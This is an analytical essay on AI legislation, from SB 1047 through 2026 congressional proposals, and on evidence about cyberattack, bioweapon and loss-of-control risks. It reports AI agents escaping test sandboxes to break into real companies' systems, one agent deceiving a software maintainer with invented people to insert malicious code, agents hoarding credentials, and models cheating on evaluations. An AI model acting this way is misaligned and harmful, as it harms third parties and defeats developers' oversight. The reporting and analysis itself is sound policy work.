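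Finally, Lofgren feared that companies would leave California or withhold models from it, as Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe. Wiener answered that leaving would not help them, because the bill applied to any covered developer that did business in the state. His answer did not address withholding, which Meta had been willing to do even in Europe, a much larger market than California.

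### The other House Democrats

On August 15, Lofgren and seven colleagues (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they described the bill as skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Lofgren's letter of the week before had not mentioned misuse. Adding it made the description more accurate, but it also meant that the eight members were now playing down risks such as engineered pathogens, not just extinction.

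They added that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products", and difficult or impossible to certify certain outcomes. This common complaint from opponents overstated what the bill required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that even an earlier draft required only "reasonable assurance" and explicitly stated that this did not mean full certainty.

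A committee of the State Assembly amended the bill the same day. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the threat of perjury charges and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. The committee also limited the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster had occurred. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that Anthropic had suggested several of the changes.

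On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had improved the bill but that he should still not let it pass. They supported the whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the new public reporting requirements. But they said that the bill still put "speculative misuse" ahead of misuse that was already happening, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. They cited testimony to the Science Committee by Emily Bender, a linguist who has argued that hype about the end of humanity obscures the real harm AI does.

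Lofgren and Eshoo also proposed preventing AI-assisted weapons in a different way, by having the federal government control the physical tools needed to make them. These controls would work whichever model an attacker used, including a foreign one, and would not burden AI developers. But they would do nothing about cyberattacks, for which an attacker needs little more than a computer.

Lastly, they argued that states should leave this subject to Congress, because AI crosses borders and affects competition with China. Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He wrote that members who believed this should pass a federal law, which could override California's. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by December 2026.

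Khanna had already issued a statement, which Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduces. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation but thought the bill would be ineffective and punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. He wanted lawmakers to start with labels on AI-generated products, then strengthen privacy rules and adopt antitrust measures. All three could be worth passing, but none would stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. His concern for small businesses applies more to the bill's indirect effect on open models than to its direct requirements.

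Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful" in a statement preserved on Longterm Wiki as *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She relied on Lofgren's letter and on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned that the bill would hurt California's AI industry. In the surviving text, Pelosi objected on grounds of expertise and innovation and did not complain that the bill neglected present harms, so she does not really belong among the people who think talk of extinction is a distraction.

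### The veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

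Newsom agreed with the House Democrats that rules should rest on evidence, but he disagreed with them about the danger and the role of the states. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He said a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. His worry about smaller models supports a broader law, which Lofgren would probably have liked even less.

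Lofgren commended him the same day, saying in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose" and that the federal government should handle the issue. Her and her colleagues' influence on Newsom is hard to judge, because Google, Mozilla and many investors also opposed the bill and his message does not mention the members' letters. The letters probably made a veto easier for a Democratic governor to defend, since he could point to senior members of his own party who wanted one.

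Wiener denied that the bill was about imaginary dangers. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms, and that the question was whether to let large AI models make it easier for them.

### Three meanings of "distraction"

In her letter to Wiener, Lofgren made a version of the broader charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, though she did not use the word "distraction." The charge can mean three things, each of which depends on different evidence: that catastrophe bills take up legislators' limited time, that frightening stories take up the public's limited attention, or that AI companies talk about extinction to keep regulators away from the damage the companies already do.

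Lofgren's complaint is closest to the first meaning, and California's 2024 legislative session gives it little support. Besides SB 1047, the legislature passed 17 AI bills that Newsom signed, some of them on deepfakes and labeling, according to Tony Samp, who leads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper and was quoted in Roll Call. The eight House members had noted that California was considering more than 30 other AI bills, which they wrote had "a firmer evidentiary basis". That is a reason to prefer those bills, but the legislature was still considering them, so SB 1047 had not pushed them off the agenda. One important bill on Wiener's list, AB 2930 on bias in automated decisions, did fail that year, but business groups had fought it because of its own requirements.

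Time is much scarcer in Congress, which passes few technology laws and often puts them into large packages. A fight over frontier models could easily push a privacy bill out of such a package. Still, extinction has not taken up much of the congressional agenda. The Senate's 2024 road map barely mentioned it, and the best-known AI measure Congress has passed since then, the Take It Down Act, is about intimate deepfakes. Lack of time may explain why Congress does so little about AI, but it is hard to blame the people who warn of extinction for that.

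Researchers have tested the second meaning, about public attention, most directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

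The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their topics would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated present harms lower than those who read nothing.

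The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance could explain a result, after allowing for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
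| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
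| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, people became slightly more worried about present harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

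The only result that fits the distraction theory is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger, each person rated every kind of outcome instead of only one, and there was no fall. The published figures imply that the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which would rule out a drop as large as the one in the second experiment, though not a very small one.

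These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't displace other worries. They are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because participants answered soon after a single reading. The rating scales also let participants be very worried about everything, whereas a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between a hearing on pathogens and a hearing on biased hiring software, even if the chair is equally worried about both. So the experiments don't settle whether catastrophe bills take legislative time from other bills. Settling that would require a record of what legislators dropped to make room, and the California record suggests that catastrophe bills did not take time from others.

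The third meaning is an accusation about motives, that AI companies want lawmakers to worry about catastrophe and forget everything else. The fight over SB 1047 fits it badly, because the bill was devoted to catastrophe and many AI companies opposed it. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, and its allies, called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" and cited the House Democrats' letter. Wiener had warned Lofgren that a number of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on present harms.

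Lofgren was arguing against specific rules on catastrophic risk, and in this case the companies benefited from the argument that present harms should come first. Someone who suspects a diversion could reply, as a defender of Vance might, that companies like vague talk of danger and fight only the bills that would bind them, but that is a reason to pass such rules.

Gandhi accepted that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation, and said the country needed a "both/and" approach. Such an approach is hard to carry out in a legislature with little time, but California came close in 2024, and a growing number of House Democrats have since tried it.

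### House Democrats since the veto

After the veto of SB 1047, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members who had sought the veto to pass the parts of the bill they had said they liked. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* lists whistleblower protections among these. The request was a fair test of whether the members objected to the bill or to any law on the subject.

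California acted first. Newsom had appointed a group of experts, including Li, to study frontier models, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. According to Wiener's office, the bill put the leading developers' voluntary safety practices into law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The argument that states should defer to Congress became awkward for Democrats in 2025, when Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. That November Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote a letter opposing a moratorium and President Trump's planned order against state laws. She defended the states as closest to the people already suffering from deepfakes, scams and "automated systems that entrench bias" (Matsui, 2025). Matsui emphasized present harms, as Lofgren had in 2024, but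 to protect state AI laws rather than to stop one.

Lofgren's position has shifted, though perhaps less than it seems. On June 25, 2026, the Science Committee approved ten AI bills. One, which Obernolte and Valerie Foushee sponsored, would establish in law a federal center to measure the risks of advanced AI. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) called it "critical legislation". She also praised a bill that would have NIST keep a database of AI flaws that pose security and safety risks.

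Zoe Lofgren's support for a center that measures AI risks is unsurprising, since she said in 2024 that the science was immature and that the federal government should lead. Such a center would improve the science without requiring developers to do anything. Lofgren did not mention weapons or loss of control in her statement, and she did not say that she had been wrong about SB 1047. Her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026) listed young people's exposure to AI, data centers and community colleges as the Democratic priorities that Republicans had blocked that day. She has accepted that the government should study catastrophic risk, but she may still think that other harms matter more.

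Eshoo and Cárdenas left Congress in January 2025. Khanna's position is harder to compare over time, because he did not say in his 2024 statement what he thought of catastrophic risk. Much of the change among House Democrats has come from members who did not sign the letter to Newsom.

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, signed the 2023 letter that questioned the rigor of AI safety research, and she now co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI. At the June markup she advanced measures on labeling AI-generated content, testing frontier models, and data centers' use of energy and water, according to her office (2026). The committee approved them on the same day, which is slight evidence that work on catastrophic risk need not displace work on present harms.

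In August 2026, Greg Casar cited the recent hacking by AI models in a letter asking Speaker Johnson for hearings, a sign that concern about catastrophic risk was spreading to the Democratic Party's left. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, whose members campaign mostly on wages, health care and corporate power. Someone who distrusts AI companies on jobs or privacy can easily distrust them on catastrophic risk too, so progressives can take up the newer worry without giving up their concern about present harms. In the Senate, Cantwell combined the two concerns in the framework she outlined that October.

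Other Democrats have gone further. On September 16, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act on AI immediately (Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In November, Beyer joined Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in proposing a broad AI safety law (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs was in the House in 2024 but did not sign the letter against SB 1047.

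*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this proposal with Trahan's revised bill and one by Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, giving it more control over releases than SB 1047 would have. All three would also leave states free to set stronger rules, which Lofgren and Eshoo had opposed on this subject.

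Lofgren's point about immature tests applies to these proposals at least as strongly as it did to SB 1047. The California bill left developers to judge the risk of their own models, subject to audits and lawsuits. A regulator that blocks a model has to defend its decision against a company with a lot of money at stake, which it can do only if its tests are good enough to convince a judge.

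## Whether the risk can still be called hypothetical

Ted Cruz said in July 2024 that the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical", and a month later Zoe Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. They come from different parties and want different laws, but both relied on the claim that the evidence of catastrophic danger was thin. Speaker Johnson made a similar claim in September 2026, when he called the warnings overstated. The claim that the evidence was thin was largely right in mid-2024. By December 2026 it was wrong about cyberattacks and much weaker about loss of control, but the public evidence on biological weapons was still thin.

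A risk can be called hypothetical because the harm hasn't happened, or because nobody has shown that it could. Nobody has traced mass casualties to an AI system, so an AI catastrophe is still hypothetical in the first sense, as next year's hurricanes are. Tests of what AI systems can do provide evidence on whether such a catastrophe could happen.

### Cyberattack

In May 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, published its first technical results. Leading models could solve hacking exercises written for high-school students but struggled with those for university students. Anyone who read the results that summer had good reason to doubt that a chatbot could take down a power grid.

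Two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into a real company's servers during a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the models to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, got online, and looked for solutions to the test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

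The intrusion did not improve the models' scores. Most of the models already had the answers they needed, but they had read about the test online and wrongly inferred that OpenAI's grading required more. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own models.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the models had internet access although they had been told they did not. One copied credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Neither of the two organizations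 Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems* describes another case from January 2026. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer.

These were real intrusions, but they did little damage. The Claude models got in by basic means such as weak passwords, so the victims' poor security explains those intrusions as much as the models do. The companies had also switched off protections that they apply to their public products. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when it ran them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A skeptic can fairly cite that figure about chatbots on sale, but it is less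 reassuring about models that a developer is still testing or that somebody has stolen.

AISI has since measured the same ability under more controlled conditions. It builds simulated company networks and has a model attack them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network with a planted way in. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

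For its next test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted entry point. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had solved it. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

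| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is unlikely to be luck alone. A model whose true success rate on this network was below about 78 percent would do that less than one time in 20. But all the runs were on a single network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed against others.

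The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security staff were watching the network, that it was smaller than most corporate networks, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The lack of defenders matters a lot because the AI tools that criminals now use are easy to detect. But AISI called its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do.

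OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the "elite" challenges in a set using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did solve 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

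Crime has changed more slowly than test results. In September British officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. By late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency also said none of the weaknesses involved was new and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

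The objection that AISI tested models without their safeguards may not hold for long. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and AISI found earlier in 2026 that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before. If that gap stays the same, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that the gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

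The 2026 incidents were not catastrophes, and they did far less than the $500 million in damage that counted as critical harm under SB 1047. Hackers have exceeded that threshold without AI. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government attributed to the Russian military, did about $10 billion in damage. Harm on this scale therefore has a precedent, but it is still uncertain how much easier AI makes it to repeat.

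### Biological weapons

In AISI's May 2024 tests, leading models answered expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. Knowing the answers is different from making a weapon, though, and the studies of human users were reassuring. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared teams that planned a mock attack with and without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Lofgren described the evidence fairly in her August 2024 letter to Scott Wiener.

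The best public evidence since then also favors the skeptics. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Using a harmless virus, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no technical instruction. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

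Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI users succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than those figures suggest, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. When the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowers the success rate) to 2.62. The AI users also tended to get further through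 the procedures before failing. These results are consistent with modest help and count against the idea that models of that period could turn an untrained person into a competent virologist.

The trial's implications are less clear for the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer. Some participants failed for reasons that may persist with newer models, since laboratory work depends on physical skills that are hard to learn from text. Others failed because the models gave them wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a better model could easily make fewer of those mistakes. People may also have become better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial tested novices working alone, so it has little bearing on how much a model would help someone with a biology degree.

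Developers rate their newer models as more dangerous. In its system card, Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

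A rating like this is a decision about safeguards as well as a finding about a model. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The trial included models from that series, and they gave people with roughly that training no significant advantage. Anthropic's caution was still reasonable, because a model can show no significant effect in a trial even when its developer cannot rule one out. But a member of Congress who treats the rating as proof that a chatbot can guide a novice to a pathogen is claiming more than the public evidence supports.

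### Loss of control

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Cruz cited in 2024, found broad agreement among experts that general-purpose AI was not yet capable enough to escape human control. Evidence that a model might deceive people came mostly from scenarios that researchers had contrived.

The intrusion at Hugging Face fits the first half of the definition of loss of control, since the models acted against OpenAI's intentions. One agent (a model working through a task on its own) wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went on. Other agents refused to take part. The intrusion mostly doesn't fit the second half, that the developers cannot stop the models, because OpenAI shut the runs down once it understood what was happening, though that took a long time. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized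 internet access in late May, and after its security staff closed the routes they knew about in early July, the agents found new ones within days.

Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a model acting on bad aims, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was a simulation. This explanation is persuasive for some of the runs, but less so for the four in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on. Encouragingly, a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic warns against reading much into so few cases.

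AISI then had its own incident in late July, when it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in a single sustained episode, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. OpenAI notes that the instructions said which networks were part of the exercise. AISI couldn't be certain whether or when the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people.

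Less dramatic cheating is common. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. In December the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, reported how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Two models, Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent), cheated in more than half of their runs.

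A difference that large between capable models suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating if they choose to, which is good news for both sides. But an agent that cheated on only 0.8 percent of tasks would still cheat 8,000 times in a million, although nobody knows whether the rates in Gray Swan's scenarios carry over to ordinary work. A good score on one test also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, the immediate predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer, attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

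This behavior is several steps short of a catastrophe. The rule-breaking would have to continue in ordinary use, with safeguards on, and AISI saw no clear sign of that.

It would also have to serve some purpose that outlasts the task, because an agent that cheats on a test usually has no reason to continue once the test is over. The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but OpenAI found that some of its agents had strayed from their tasks and begun collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. That is close to what Yoshua Bengio warned the Senate about in 2023.

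Then people would have to fail to stop the system even after they noticed what it was doing, which has not happened. Finally, the system would need a way to do enormous damage, such as attacking a power grid or helping to release a pathogen, so this step depends partly on the dangers already discussed. A skeptic can accept every incident from 2026 and still think that one of these steps is very unlikely. But skeptics can no longer say, as they reasonably could in 2024, that AI systems act against their developers' wishes only in contrived experiments.

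### Why estimates of extinction are judgments

Evan Hubinger and Elon Musk put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 percent or more. They can't measure that risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, so they are reporting how worried they are after thinking about the subject. Their knowledge still makes their judgment worth hearing.

One way to reach such a figure is to estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. For the four steps above, giving each a 50 percent chance yields about 6 percent, while giving each 10 percent yields 0.01 percent. Two people could reach these different figures after reading the same incident reports, and both would still have to estimate how likely the resulting catastrophe is to kill everyone.

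Informed people disagree less than that, but still by a lot. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, asked specialists and forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3 percent and the median forecaster 0.38 percent, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both groups gave their estimates in 2022, before most of the events described here.

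Checkable forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Before the novice trial, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27 percent of the AI users to finish the core tasks, about five times the share who did. On hacking, experts underestimated AI's progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

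No test can confirm Hubinger's figure, and a legislator is entitled to give it little weight or to insist that a bill be based on what models have demonstrably done. But when Johnson calls a 10 percent risk overstated, he is making a lower estimate, and he hasn't published any measurements either. Representative Beyer's argument is less vulnerable to this lack of measurements because it requires only a one-in-a-thousand chance, though that too is a judgment.

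Skeptics sometimes argue that people have predicted disaster from new technology many times and that AI has not caused one. That experience is evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the danger were real. A model that struggles with a university hacking exercise will not bring down a power grid, whether or not its successors could, so years without a catastrophe from such models should hardly change anyone's mind about the successors. In AISI's records, for example, no model had completed The Last Ones until April 2026, but by November two models were solving a harder network in every completed run.

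By the same reasoning, the record will become more useful to skeptics over time. If models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra are widely used for several years and serious attacks do not increase, that will be real evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. It would be weaker evidence about extinction, because people can only observe a record in which extinction has not happened.

### What would change each side's mind

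Some possible observations would count for one side or the other well before any catastrophe.

| Danger | Would support the warnings | Would support the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A model breaks into a network while defenders are actively resisting it, or an attack run mainly by AI cuts off power or water | Open models match GPT-6.2 Astra for a year or more without a large rise in serious damage |
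| Biological weapons | A larger trial of current models finds that novices succeed several times as often with AI | A trial large enough to detect a doubling finds no gain |
| Loss of control | An agent keeps operating after its developers try to stop it, or breaks rules in ordinary use for a purpose unrelated to its task | Rule-breaking becomes rarer as models become more capable, including when they cannot tell a test from real work |

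The biology trial would be the easiest of these to arrange. If about 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need a little over 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The researchers could use a harmless virus again, so the trial would put nobody at much risk. Evidence about the other two dangers is harder to get safely, because the most convincing tests need realistic conditions, and in July 2026 such conditions let the agents reach people who had never agreed to take part.

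## How much the objections shape committee agendas

Incident reports and laboratory trials affect legislation only if members of Congress look at them, which they mostly do in committee. A chair who thinks the warnings are overblown can decline to hold hearings on them, invite witnesses who agree, or leave safety bills off the schedule. Any committee member can also offer amendments. Each of these actions would count as influence by the skeptics if a member without their views would have acted differently.

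It is hard to tell how much Ted Cruz's objections shape the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda, because nobody can observe what another chair would have done in 2026. His record can be compared with that of Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee before him, with that of a Judiciary subcommittee that held its own AI hearings during her tenure, and with those of other Republican chairs under the same president. Amendments leave the clearest record because they show whose wording went into a bill. There is almost no record of hearings that never took place, since chairs rarely announce that they have refused one.

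### Senate Commerce under Cantwell and Cruz

The table lists the main AI hearings and markups of the Senate Commerce Committee and its subcommittees. The second column names the chair of the full committee, even for subcommittee hearings.

| Date | Chair | Hearing or markup | Witnesses or AI bills | Was catastrophic risk a subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 12, 2023 | Cantwell | "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence" | Two technology trade groups, a Carnegie Mellon professor and a human rights group | Barely; Cruz dismissed it in a statement |
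| July 11, 2024 | Cantwell | "The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant" | Ryan Calo, Amba Kak, Morgan Reed and a Mozilla executive | Barely; JD Vance questioned the motives for raising it |
| July 31, 2024 | Cantwell | Markup | Ten AI bills, one of them on the AI Safety Institute | Partly, through the institute's testing |
| Nov. 19, 2024 | Cantwell | "Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams" | A Berkeley professor, Consumer Reports, a company that verifies images, and the mother of a deepfake victim | No |
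| May 8, 2025 | Cruz | "Winning the AI Race" | Executives of OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft | Not a main subject |
| Sept. 10, 2025 | Cruz | "AI've Got a Plan" | Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser | Not a main subject |
| Oct. 8 and 29, 2025 | Cruz | "Shut Your App" | A journalist and a commentator, then Google and Meta | No |
| March 3, 2026 | Cruz | "Less Hype, More Help" | Executives of Rad AI and Siemens, among others | No |
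| Aug. 5, 2026 | Cruz | Markup | Bills on chatbots, young people's privacy and AI toys | No |
| Sept. 16, 2026 | Cruz | Markup | The JAWBONE Act | Only in Cantwell's objection |

Cantwell's hearings dealt with transparency, privacy and fraud. She had never really put catastrophic risk on the committee's agenda, so Cruz did not take it off. Since Cantwell wanted more regulation of AI than Cruz did, the lack of a hearing on catastrophe under him is weaker evidence of his influence than it first appears.

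The choice of witnesses changed more. Cantwell's panels mixed industry representatives with critics such as Kak. In May 2025 all four of Cruz's witnesses were technology executives, and that September the only witness was the official responsible for the White House plan under discussion. Cruz also held two full committee hearings on jawboning (Senate Commerce Committee hearing notices, 2025). Cantwell would probably not have held those hearings in that form.

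Subcommittee chairs chose similar themes. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, led the March 2026 hearing and wanted witnesses to describe "real-world AI success stories", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd*. Hill Heat's *AI Safety, Productivity, and Health Care* (2026) lists the witnesses. On July 30, 2026, another subcommittee examined how AI could improve communications networks and which "burdensome regulations" discouraged investment in them (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the same day that its models had broken into three organizations' systems.

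The timing was a coincidence, since Senate committees normally announce hearings at least a week ahead. But the Senate Commerce Committee had time to hold one afterward. Its page *Chairman Cruz Announces November 18 Markup* (2026) lists notices from mid-July to mid-November, including nomination hearings but none on the intrusions or Jacob Coxon's warning. Cruz's committee oversees NIST, which houses the federal center that tests advanced models, so it was an obvious place to ask what had gone wrong.

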